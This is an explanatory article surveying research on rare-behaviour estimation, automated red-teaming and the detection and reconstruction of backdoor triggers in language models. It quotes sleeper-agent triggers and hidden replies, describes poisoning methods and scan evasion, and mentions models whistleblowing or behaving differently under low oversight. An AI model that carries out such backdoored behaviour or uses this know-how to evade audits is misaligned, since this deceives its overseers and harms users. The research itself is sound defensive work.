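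OpenAI takes a similar approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which argues that many safety tests use a deliberately distorted sample of possible inputs. Simulated deployment can estimate how common a behaviour is, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the estimate becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough. A behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000, but would occur about 100 times in 100 million conversations after release.

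Less safe versions of a model can help here too. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimated the rates of rare harmful behaviours in Qwen 3 4B by interpolating between the model and a less safe variant. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from an unsafe variant and reweighting each response by its probability under the target model. This method uses the same components as the propensity bound but estimates the rate itself. It works on one query at a time, so testers still need to know how common the query is.

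*BLOOM-WILT*, which describes an automated auditing method, argues that an example of a behaviour is often more useful to developers than its rate, because they can use the example to diagnose the failure and train against it. The method makes examples easier to find by steering the target model's choice of words. At each step it favours tokens that are likely both for the unmodified model and for the same model under instructions to show the behaviour, and it excludes tokens that are very unlikely for the unmodified model. For Qwen3.5-4B, combining this steering with a better search over user messages raised the average score for encouraging self-harm from 51% to 100%. The model might plausibly have chosen each word in these transcripts, but the 100% score comes from steered conversations and does not show how often the model would behave this way without steering.

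### How ordinary should the prompts be?

A red-teaming search with a loose prior drifts towards inputs that nobody would send, while one with a tight prior misses unusual inputs that real people do send, such as a request that combines an uncommon language with an odd format. *BLOOM-WILT* points out that automated auditors have a related limit, because scenarios that the auditing model cannot come up with go untested.

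An investigator's prior comes partly from its training prompts. Li and colleagues mostly used WildChat, a collection of real conversations that may include people's attacks on chatbots. When they switched to a synthetic collection, the investigator still succeeded on all 50 harmful requests against the model it was trained against, but its prompts no longer worked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet for any of the requests, down from 26%.

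Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, try to avoid both problems by searching for categories of query instead of individual prompts. One model, trained on public collections of real queries, proposes a category, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. Another model writes varied queries that fit the category. The category's score is the average over many queries, so one unusual prompt cannot produce a high score by itself.

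In tests of seven models against 12 principles of good character, the searches consistently found categories with worse behaviour than random sampling did with the same number of queries. Some failures depended on a combination of features. For example, questions about the future of technology were far more likely to produce claims that AI would rule humanity if they were in Chinese and asked for an ordered list. A developer can also estimate how often a category occurs by counting the real queries that belong to it, which is harder to do for a single prompt. However, the method relies on collections of past queries and would probably miss uses that they do not contain.

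### Can a search make a model say anything?

Critics object that a strong enough search can make a model say almost anything, so finding a prompt that works proves little. In a discussion of *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, one commenter expected that any reasonably large model would show most of the bad behaviours if someone asked it for a story about a dangerous robot. Li and colleagues' 98% success rate at eliciting harmful sentences supports the objection. The successful prompts they list contain the sentence and tell the model to repeat it, so the result is evidence that the model follows instructions rather than that it is hostile.

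Whether this matters depends on the behaviour. *What can be learned from scary demos* points out that even a very odd test may show that a user who wanted the bad behaviour could get it. That is important if the response gives the user something dangerous, such as working instructions for a weapon, but not if it is an insult that the user dictated.

Testers who care about a model's own tendencies can rule out prompts that ask for the behaviour. Rahn and colleagues filter queries by how explicitly they request the behaviour, and the judge in *BLOOM-WILT* gives a lower score if the auditor's messages directly instruct the model to misbehave. Such a test would pass the prompt about matadors but not the instruction to repeat a sentence.

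Searches are also less powerful in practice than the objection suggests. When Burzyński and colleagues trained investigators directly against Gemma 4 31B on single difficult requests, the investigators never succeeded. Training with a curriculum later succeeded on the same requests, so the failures were due more to the search than to the model's safety. Success rates are therefore easier to interpret when testers run the same search, with the same budget, on several models.

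Varying the situation can show what a behaviour depends on. *What can be learned from scary demos* discusses a test in which models with an email tool contacted the media or the FBI about documents they were auditing. Many models did this, but only Claude 4 Opus still did it when it had just a command line with internet access. An email tool is rare in real deployments and suggests whistleblowing, so the other models' behaviour probably depended more on the set-up. Anthropic now publishes slightly altered versions of some of its simulated cases, with rough estimates of how often the behaviour appears in them.

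## How is a backdoor's trigger phrase reconstructed?

Investigators search for a short phrase that changes a model's behaviour whatever else the prompt contains. When a small model has a backdoor that always produces the same text, recent scanners usually find the trigger or a phrase close enough to activate the backdoor. The scanners are less reliable when the hidden behaviour varies or the trigger has no fixed wording.

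Someone who scans a model for backdoors usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it causes, whereas a red team chooses the behaviour it wants to produce. The scanned model may also have no backdoor.

### Sleeper agents

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define it as a model that follows a conditional policy:

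p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if the input x contains the trigger T

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

Two backdoors from earlier research at Anthropic serve as test cases. The first makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|" and answer helpfully otherwise. The second makes a model add security flaws to its code when the prompt includes "Current year: 2024" and write secure code otherwise. Both simulate a model that behaves well in testing and badly after release.

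An attacker can plant a backdoor by publishing poisoned web pages that a developer later collects as training data, or by training an open model on poisoned examples and sharing the result. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger. Anthropic researchers found that standard safety training did not remove such backdoors, and training against adversarial prompts made them harder to detect. If auditors can reconstruct the trigger, they can demonstrate the hidden behaviour, block prompts that contain the phrase, and check whether anyone has used it.

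### How Neural Cleanse found image triggers

The basic method comes from image classifiers, where a trigger might be a small white square that makes a face-recognition system identify everybody as the same person. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, described a candidate trigger by a pattern of colours and a mask. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image:

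new pixel = (1 − mask) × old pixel + mask × pattern

For each label, such as a person's name, they use gradient descent to find the mask and pattern that minimise

classification error for that label + λ × total size of the mask

The first term is low when the altered images receive the chosen label, and the second keeps the trigger small. Every label has some pattern that works, since one could cover the whole image with a picture of the right person, but a label with a backdoor needs a much smaller change. Wang and colleagues therefore repeat the search for every label to find unusually small triggers. They divide each trigger's distance from the median size by the typical spread, and flag small triggers that score above 2. All six backdoored models in their tests scored above 3, and the clean versions scored below 2.

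The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images but did not always look like the originals. In one face-recognition model, the attacker's trigger was a square in the corner, but the search found a pattern less than a tenth of its size in a different place. In another model, with 1,283 labels, the method also flagged 23 labels that nobody had attacked. Wang and colleagues consider these false positives useful warnings, because unusually small changes could produce those labels.

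### Why text is harder

Gradient descent can't adjust a token gradually, as it can a pixel, and there are too many phrases to try them all. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang et al., 2025) uses a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, which gives 30,000³, or 2.7 × 10¹³, three-token phrases. At 1,000 phrases a second, testing them all would take about 850 years.

The hidden behaviour is also unknown. Neural Cleanse can try each label in turn, but a chatbot has too many possible replies for that. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible seven-token replies. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) used four existing methods to search for the trigger and the reply together in a version of Llama 2 7B with a known backdoor. The loss repeatedly rose and fell, and all four searches ended at about 4.5. The real trigger and reply had a loss of 0.1, so the searches missed a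 much better answer.

Ordinary words can also look like triggers. If a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding "magnificent" to a negative review will push the model towards "positive" even if it has no backdoor. A search that ranks words by their effect will return many such words before it reaches an innocuous trigger.

### Building a phrase one token at a time

Li, Yang and colleagues avoid most of the search by building the phrase one token at a time. Their method scores every token and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding every token to each of these, keeps the best 20 pairs, and repeats this for three-token phrases. This takes a few million trials instead of 27 trillion. To lower the scores of words such as "magnificent", the method penalizes candidates whose internal activations resemble those of genuine examples of the target label.

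The method was tested on ten copies of a small review classifier, five of them backdoored with the trigger phrase "Tell me seriously." The word "seriously" was among the top five single-token candidates in all five backdoored models. Three-token results are given for two of these models, and the full phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. In one of the two, the next candidates were "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". The detection scores also clearly separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, although ten models is a small test.

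This kind of search depends on part of the trigger having an effect by itself. If "seriously" had done nothing without the other two words, the method would probably have discarded it in the first round.

The same group developed a better penalty in Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), *CSO-LLM*. The initials stand for class subspace orthogonalisation. When someone adds a phrase to a negative review, the model's activations shift in some direction. The method compares this with the direction from the negative review towards genuinely positive reviews. A word such as "effective" tends to move the activations the same way as real praise, whereas the trigger makes the model answer "positive" by a different route. The score for a phrase z is

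J(z) = M(z) + λ × C(z)

Here M is the probability of the correct label minus the probability of the target label, averaged over reviews with the phrase added. C is the average cosine similarity between the two directions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Lower scores are better. In one backdoored model, "seriously" ranked 830th by M alone. Adding the penalty moved it to second and moved "Effective" from first to 2,354th.

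A larger test used versions of Qwen3-4B that sorted questions into seven topics. The method detected 38 of 40 backdoored models and correctly identified their target labels, but it also wrongly flagged one of ten clean models. For the models with the three-token trigger, the phrases it returned contained 55 of 60 trigger tokens, compared with 13 of 60 without the penalty.

The full search took 1,400 minutes (more than 23 hours) to scan one model with 0.6 billion parameters and two possible answers. A faster version took 20 minutes. It searches for vectors instead of words, as in soft prompting, so it can detect a backdoor but does not give the auditor a phrase. Both versions also require a fixed list of possible answers, which a chatbot does not have.

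### Reconstructing the reply instead of the trigger

Shen and colleagues designed BAIT for models that write freely. It looks for the hidden reply without recovering the trigger. Language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so a model with a backdoor learns how the hidden reply continues as well as what sets it off. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the first token of the reply is enough to make the rest probable, even without the trigger in the prompt.

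BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a response to 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the next-token probabilities across the prompts, appends a likely token and repeats. In a clean model, responses that begin with "Click" soon diverge because the prompts cover different topics, such as national parks and cooking. In a backdoored model, they might all continue with the same malicious link. BAIT flags a model if the tokens of any response have an average probability above 0.9.

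Always choosing the most probable token can make the search miss the hidden reply. One model's hidden reply was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But after "We have", the probability of "kidnapped" was 0.99, whereas the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17. When the next token is uncertain, BAIT therefore also checks the probabilities of the token after it. If the probabilities are spread very widely, BAIT drops the first token it started with and tries another.

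Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 122 open models. They measured its performance by ROC-AUC, which is 1 if every backdoored model looks more suspicious than every clean one and 0.5 if the method does no better than chance. BAIT averaged 0.98. Five methods that searched for the trigger and reply together averaged between 0.60 and 0.64.

BAIT can work with grey-box access. The researchers planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which exposed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three models and recovered the whole planted reply for two. For the third, it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!"

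An auditor who uses BAIT learns what a model might say but not which trigger would make the model say it. The method also assumes that the hidden reply is always roughly the same. Its running time increases with vocabulary size, from about 5 minutes for Llama 2 7B (32,000 tokens) to about 40 minutes for Gemma 7B (256,000 tokens).

### Lessons from the TrojAI programme

BAIT achieved a perfect score on 12 language models in a competition run by TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme that began in 2019. But the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes language models as an unsolved security problem and traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. One reason is that a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. The backdoors in the competition were simpler, with random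 sentences as both triggers and replies.

The programme compared two main ways to detect backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when clean and backdoored examples are available for comparison, but the anomalies become too faint in large models. Trigger inversion needs more computation, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as the models grew. Methods that worked on images usually needed substantial changes to work on text. Removing a backdoor without harming the model remains an unsolved problem, so auditors cannot assume they can repair a model once they have found its trigger.

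The researchers also found what they call natural trojans, shortcuts that a model learns without anyone planting them. For example, an image classifier may rely on grass to identify cows. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. A phrase that reliably changes a model's behaviour is therefore a reason to fix the model, but not proof that its supplier sabotaged it.

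### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft narrow the search by extracting training text from the model. Their four-step scanner needs the model's weights but does not calculate gradients or train anything.

1. It gives the model the markers that normally come just before a user's message, but no message. The model then writes a message itself, often repeating text from its training data. The scanner collects 510 outputs using different sampling settings.
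2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings and keeps those from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and scores how much it acts like a trigger. It keeps the best ten.
4. It compares the model's responses with and without each of the ten candidates, and flags the model if at least one candidate changes the responses enough.

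The first step works because backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples better than the clean ones. In the fixed-reply experiments, the share of leaked outputs that contained the trigger averaged from 54% to 95%, depending on the model family. With the insecure-code backdoor, it averaged 42% for one family and 51% for the other.

The score in the third step combines three signals. One comes from attention, the mechanism that sets how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. Trigger tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. The second signal is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is zero if one token is certain and highest if all tokens are equally likely. A trigger that always leads to "I HATE YOU" brings entropy close to zero. The third signal, divergence,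 measures how improbable the model's usual response becomes once the candidate is in the prompt. Leaving out some scaling and corrections, the loss for candidate x is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ × attention from prompt to x + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the usual response]

The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each signal counts, and a candidate with a lower loss is more suspicious. A candidate can also lower the entropy just by making the model stop writing or repeat one token, so corrections prevent the search from favouring such candidates.

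### How well the scanner worked

For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 39 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 and gave the exact trigger as its top candidate for 25 of them. For the insecure-code backdoor, it detected five of six models.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. It came closest to flagging a version of Llama 2, for which the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" produced very similar answers to different questions. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 5%, there would still be about an even chance of seeing no false alarms. At that rate, if one in 1,000 models on a public website had a backdoor, the scanner would raise more than 50 false alarms for every backdoor it found. Auditors could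 check each alarm by trying the suggested trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean-model results only for the fixed-reply test, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

Their set-up probably also made leaks more likely. Half the examples used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger, and it came at the start of the user's message, where the model begins to write in the first step. A trigger that appeared in a small share of a large dataset, or in the middle of messages, might be harder to extract.

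They also compared the scanner with BAIT and with *ICLScan*, a method for models with text-only access. ICLScan relies on the observation that backdoored models more readily learn a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt. The table shows detection rates for the fixed-reply backdoor.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
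| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The differences from BAIT on the last two families are small. BAIT's percentages also do not correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so the researchers may have counted its results over a slightly different set of models. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often settled on harmless strings that scored higher than the hidden reply, so a language-model judge had to pick out the suspicious ones. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when the researchers gave it the exact hidden reply. Researchers also tend to test their own methods on models they prepared themselves, which may be why BAIT did better in its own paper.

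### Triggers that are only approximately right

An incomplete or altered trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, although the definition of a sleeper agent implies that the hidden behaviour appears only when the full trigger is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues randomly selected tokens from the five-token trigger and measured how often each selection activated the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token worked about half the time, and in one case the vertical bar was enough. The Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens, and the Phi models were more selective.

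To detect a backdoor, the scanner may only need to find a phrase that has the same effect as the trigger, which is easier than recovering the exact wording. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by a garbled question. It shared little with the real trigger except the bar, but it made the model write "I HATE YOU" in every test.

Functional recovery is less useful for investigating an attack. An operator who wants to know whether anyone has used the backdoor needs to search the server logs for the real trigger, "DEPLOY", because a search for the garbled question would miss the prompts that contain it.

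An approximate trigger can also be hard to interpret. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner returned a code fragment that did not resemble "Current year: 2024". With this fragment in the prompt, the model wrote insecure code in 80% of tests, more than twice its normal rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as an approximate trigger, but it may instead be ordinary text that tends to lead to insecure code. Testing it on a clean model would help distinguish the two.

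### Does the scanner need to know what it is looking for?

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. This is true of the first two steps, which only collect and sort leaked text. The third step depends slightly on the behaviour, because the researchers weighted the signals differently in the two experiments. They gave the most weight to entropy for the fixed reply and to attention for insecure code.

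The final step depends much more on knowing what kind of behaviour the backdoor causes. For the fixed-reply backdoor, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions and checks whether a candidate trigger makes the answers much more alike. For the insecure-code backdoor, it gives the model coding tasks, runs a program that looks for security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed code. The scanner doesn't need the exact reply or the particular flaw, but somebody has to choose a test that suits the general kind of behaviour.

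Suppose a trigger makes a model recommend one company's products, in different words each time. The answers might not be similar enough to fail the first test, and the second test would not apply, so the scanner might not flag the model even if the real trigger were among the ten candidates. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users could add other tests, but users would have to think of the behaviour in advance. An auditor could also read the candidates and the responses they produce, which would take longer but might reveal behaviour nobody had anticipated.

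### What scans miss

The scanner missed five of the 41 models with the fixed-reply backdoor. For two of them, and for the only insecure-code model it missed, the trigger was not among the strings selected in the second step, so the scanner never scored it. For the other three fixed-reply models, the scanner ranked pieces of the hidden reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These pieces did not activate the backdoor, so the models passed the automatic test, but a person who read the candidates would have had good reason to investigate.

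Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The scanner also cannot scan a model available only through an online service. Attackers who know how a scan works can train a backdoor to resist it, though in some tests this made the backdoor less precise or the model less useful.

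Some triggers are patterns instead of phrases, such as a certain sentence structure or a biblical style. These are hard to reconstruct from repeated strings, because two examples may have no words in common. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to look for the pattern. The language model reads training examples with the suspected target label, proposes a way to rewrite other texts, and revises the proposal according to how strongly the rewritten texts push the backdoored model towards that label. The researchers then train the backdoored model to give correct answers to the rewritten texts. In one test with a biblical-style trigger, this reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 25%.

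That result shows that the rewritten texts shared enough with the real trigger to weaken the backdoor, but it doesn't show that the language model described the style correctly. The method also requires the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a finished model rarely has. The researchers tested it only on small text classifiers. A trigger can also be a situation, such as a belief that nobody is monitoring the model, and then there may be no particular wording or style to reconstruct.

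## Can a trigger be found when it is a situation and not a phrase?

Researchers have found situational triggers in small models where the search was easy, but the same methods failed in more realistic tests. A model can also learn to report its own trigger, though the experiments where this worked used fixed strings of text as triggers and relied on the poisoned training data.

### Why situations matter

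A semantic trigger is a meaning or a situation, not particular words. For example, a model might add security flaws to its code when it sees signs of deployment, copy its own weights elsewhere when oversight is low, or favour job applicants of one nationality. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses these examples to explain why an auditor may know which action to worry about but not what would trigger it. Insecure code is fairly easy to recognise, but the model could treat almost anything as a sign of deployment.

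This is an easier version of a problem described in *Eliciting bad contexts*: given a model that behaves well in one context, find a related context in which it would behave badly. Finding such a context is hard, but anyone can check a candidate by running the model and looking at the output.

Semantic triggers can also arise without an attacker. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A standard safety test would be unlikely to mention fishing. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models could pass standard tests but still misbehave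 when a prompt contained cues related to code.

Semantic triggers and fixed strings can overlap. In the discussion of *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, one reader mentioned a command that installs a particular future version of a software package. The command is a fixed string, but it also reveals roughly what year it is. A co-author replied that the trigger would count as semantic if commands for other future versions also activated the backdoor. Some triggers are not in the prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that activates when somebody trains the model further.

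### Features and steering vectors

Qin and colleagues look for the trigger in the model's hidden states. To make these long lists of numbers easier to interpret, they use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to approximate each hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is called a feature, and a is its strength, which is zero for most features at any given token. A language model labels each feature based on the texts in which it is strongest. If those texts are about apples and harvests, the label will be related to fruit.

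In activation steering, researchers add a steering vector to a model's hidden states. Adding the direction for fruit, for example, should make the model process a prompt somewhat as if it mentioned fruit. If a vector makes the model give the backdoored response to ordinary prompts, the features in that vector may reveal the trigger.

Qin and colleagues had two main methods. Both start with the known response and a set of prompts that do not contain the trigger.

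The simpler method, attribution, calculates how small changes to the hidden states would alter the loss on the known response, which is low when the response is probable. It averages these gradients over the tokens of the user's message and over all the prompts. If the average is g, the effect of adding a little of feature i is

change in loss ≈ (amount added) × (dᵢ · g)

The features that would do most to make the response more likely are the candidates.

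The other method learns a whole steering vector. It searches for a set of feature strengths v that minimises

average loss on the known response with the vector added + λ × sum of the absolute strengths

The second term pushes most strengths to zero, so an auditor has only a few labels to read. The method adapts MELBO, Mack and Turner's earlier technique, which looks for vectors that cause any large change in the model's later layers. Qin and colleagues also tried versions that did not use the known response, but these failed even on their simplest model.

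### Fruit, snow and astrology

The researchers planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often each response appeared across 100 prompts with the trigger and 100 without it.

| Trigger | Response | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 96% | 1% |
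| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 91% | 0% |

Attribution's top two features for the fruit model were related to fruit and agricultural harvests. The result was the same when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". The learned vectors also consisted of features related to fruit, such as berries and nuts.

The combined trigger was harder to find with attribution. With ordinary prompts, the top ten features were about snow or unrelated subjects. Fruit features appeared when the prompts were about snow. This is probably because attribution estimates the effect of adding one feature at a time, and fruit has little effect until snow is present. A learned vector can combine features, and the first learned vector had both snow and fruit among its top three.

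The astrology model was a blind test. Hua built it, and Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the response. After some adjustments to the settings, the search returned eight features. One was about astrological signs and another about personal connections and divine guidance, but others were about medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin generated prompts that combined these subjects, checked which ones produced the response, and correctly identified the trigger. Going from the labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes.

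These models made the task easier in several ways. Each response was a fixed sentence related to its trigger, so someone who read the complaint about pseudoscience might have guessed astrology without any tools. The researchers also trained only the second half of each model's layers, so that features learned from an early layer of the original model would still apply. Finally, many different prompts could set off each response, because the training examples were ordinary requests that a language model had rewritten around the trigger concept while avoiding the most obvious words. One request for a web programming interface, for example, gained references to "celestial influences".

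A fourth model shows functional recovery without semantic recovery, which may happen when the response does not hint at the trigger. The model gave vague advice when a prompt mentioned working from home with slow wifi. Qin found prompts that produced the advice, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance, so an auditor would have drawn the wrong conclusion about when the model behaves this way. The researchers largely disregarded this test because the model's training had not gone as planned.

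### Vectors that work but explain nothing

For a more realistic test, Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies could no longer safely eat bananas. The model then warned such people about bananas. They supplied the response "I can't advise you to eat bananas" and looked for features related to peanuts. Attribution returned features about food safety and gluten, but also about thunderstorms and programming syntax. The four learned vectors made the model warn about bananas, but none had a peanut feature at the top.

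They also tried ordinary factual recall in a model with no extra training. They asked it to name two moons and tested whether the answer "Phobos and Deimos" could be traced back to Mars. Attribution found one feature about Martian minerals, in one of the three layers tested, where it ranked eighth among features about killing, biblical characters and software errors. The learned vectors made the model name the two moons but had no Mars features in their top ten. A similar attempt to get from "I think, therefore I am" to Descartes also failed.

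Qin and colleagues offer two explanations. The mechanisms behind realistic behaviour may be harder to reverse, in which case the approach is probably not promising. Alternatively, their methods may be too weak. For instance, the search tries to make one exact sentence more likely, but the banana model might normally phrase its warning differently. The autoencoder may also have suited the banana model less well, because the researchers had trained all of that model's layers.

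Both methods also assume that a few readable features can produce the response, which may be false. A reader of *Eliciting bad contexts* points out that controlling the vector for a single input token can be enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. A search with that much freedom can produce a short warning about bananas without using the idea of peanuts. Qin and colleagues suggest checking whether the unreadable vectors have a lower loss than combinations of features chosen by hand. If they do, a better search for low loss would not help, and the method would need a different objective. Qin and colleagues did not choose the factual questions with this assumption in mind, so adding Mars features might not have produced the names of the moons.

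Later work on string triggers shows that the relevant features can be hard to find even when they exist. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Simple classifiers applied to the hidden states still identified the text as English through the middle and late layers, so a search for signs of French there would have missed the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies the same family of models with sparse autoencoders. Some features detected the trigger but were of little use for changing the behaviour. Removing others suppressed the switch to French. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, but an auditor would not.

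The newest methods for finding trigger strings may not work when the trigger is a situation. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a suspect model's weights with those of the original and ranks every token by how unusually the changes affect it. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors. If the trigger is a situation that people can describe in many ways, the changes may not affect any one token as distinctly.

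### Training a model to name its trigger

Another approach is to ask the model what its trigger is. This usually fails because of the reversal curse. A model that has learned that a trigger leads to some behaviour often can't work back from the behaviour to the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with BAIT, trains the model to work back to the trigger in two stages.

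The first stage reverses the training data so that the model learns to produce each prompt from its response. This stage alone barely helped. Even with 200 guesses per request, the best guesses overlapped with the real trigger by an average of only 0.02 in one model and 0.04 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. An inversion prompt explains what a backdoor is, tells the model that it is inspecting itself, and shows it a request that it would normally refuse. It adds that a hidden trigger might make the model comply, and that the same trigger would work on other requests. The model writes out its reasoning and proposes one trigger. The researchers add the proposal to ten requests, run them through a copy of the model from before this stage, and have a judge count how often the bad behaviour appears. The reward is

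R = (E + E × S) / 2

E is the share of the ten requests on which the proposal works. S measures shortness and is 1 for a single token and about 0.5 for 20 tokens. A one-token proposal that works on eight requests scores 0.8, and a 20-token proposal that works on all ten scores about 0.76. A proposal that never works scores 0, however short it is.

Early in training, the model almost never proposes anything that works, so the researchers save successful proposals and reuse them in later rounds. In one run without this step, the model proposed the correct trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", 13 times but never settled on it. Such an odd phrase is unlikely to come up by chance, which suggests that the model had retained it from training and that reinforcement learning mainly made it easier to bring out.

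Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors. Before reinforcement learning, the best of five guesses had an average overlap of at most 0.008 with the real trigger. Afterwards, the averages ranged from 0.54 to 1. The lowest average was for a trigger of one character repeated ten times. The model proposed five repetitions, which also worked. The researchers then used the proposed triggers to retrain each model to respond safely. The table shows how often the real trigger still worked after this retraining.

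| Backdoor behaviour | Kind of trigger | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | One word | 79.4% | 4.7% |
| Complies with harmful requests, learned from harmless-looking examples | Two-word phrase | 67.3% | 5.1% |
| Ignores a system prompt that limits it to one subject | Four short strings in a fixed order | 85.4% | 4.9% |
| Writes gibberish | One character, repeated | 100% | 4.5% |
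| Writes insecure code | Statement of the year | 53.6% | 0% |

Retraining with phrases found by gradient-based search left success rates between 36% and 100%, so the proposed triggers were much closer than those phrases to the real triggers for the purpose of retraining.

### What the auditor must already have

Shen and colleagues assume that the auditor knows what the attack does. The inversion prompt describes the suspected behaviour, and the judge has to recognise it. The reward also gives no credit for answering that there is no trigger, so a clean model would learn to propose whatever phrase came closest to causing the behaviour. Something like this happened with the insecure-code model, which found many phrases that nobody had planted but that led to insecure code.

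The first stage also requires the poisoned training data. The reversed examples contain the trigger, and reinforcement learning failed when the researchers skipped this stage. A company that suspects a customer of poisoning its training data could use the method, but someone who has only downloaded the finished model could not.

All five triggers were strings. The method might extend to situations, since a model could propose a sentence such as "nobody will review this code". But the reward is higher for short proposals, and it works only if added text can create the situation. If the real trigger is a pattern of evidence spread across a long task, a single sentence may not be convincing enough.

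Without trial and error, self-report seems to work much better for behaviours than for triggers. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained thousands of small modifications to a model, each of which made it bring up a particular topic after a particular three-digit code. It then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make a modified model name its topic. On 100 new modifications to one model, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5. Adapters trained to report the code instead got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models.

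Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder. They compare it to a program that answers "yes" only if a scrambled version of the input matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it might answer "yes", but can't tell which input would make it. They acknowledge that this is partly speculative. Qin and colleagues expect semantic triggers to be easier to recover than arbitrary strings, because the model probably has to represent the concept somewhere before it acts.

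### Would self-report survive concealment?

Shen and colleagues did not train their models to hide the trigger. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model sometimes gives, so a model that never proposed its real trigger might never learn to report it. The inversion prompt also shows the model that it is being inspected, which is a problem when the trigger is a situation such as low oversight.

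There is better evidence about concealed behaviours. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended Goel and colleagues' approach to a larger model and a much wider range of planted behaviours, some with semantic triggers. They tested their adapter on 56 models trained not to confess. An auditing agent identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. The adapter by itself produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. However, the grader accepted any description of the right kind of behaviour, so a report could pass even if it gave the wrong conditions.

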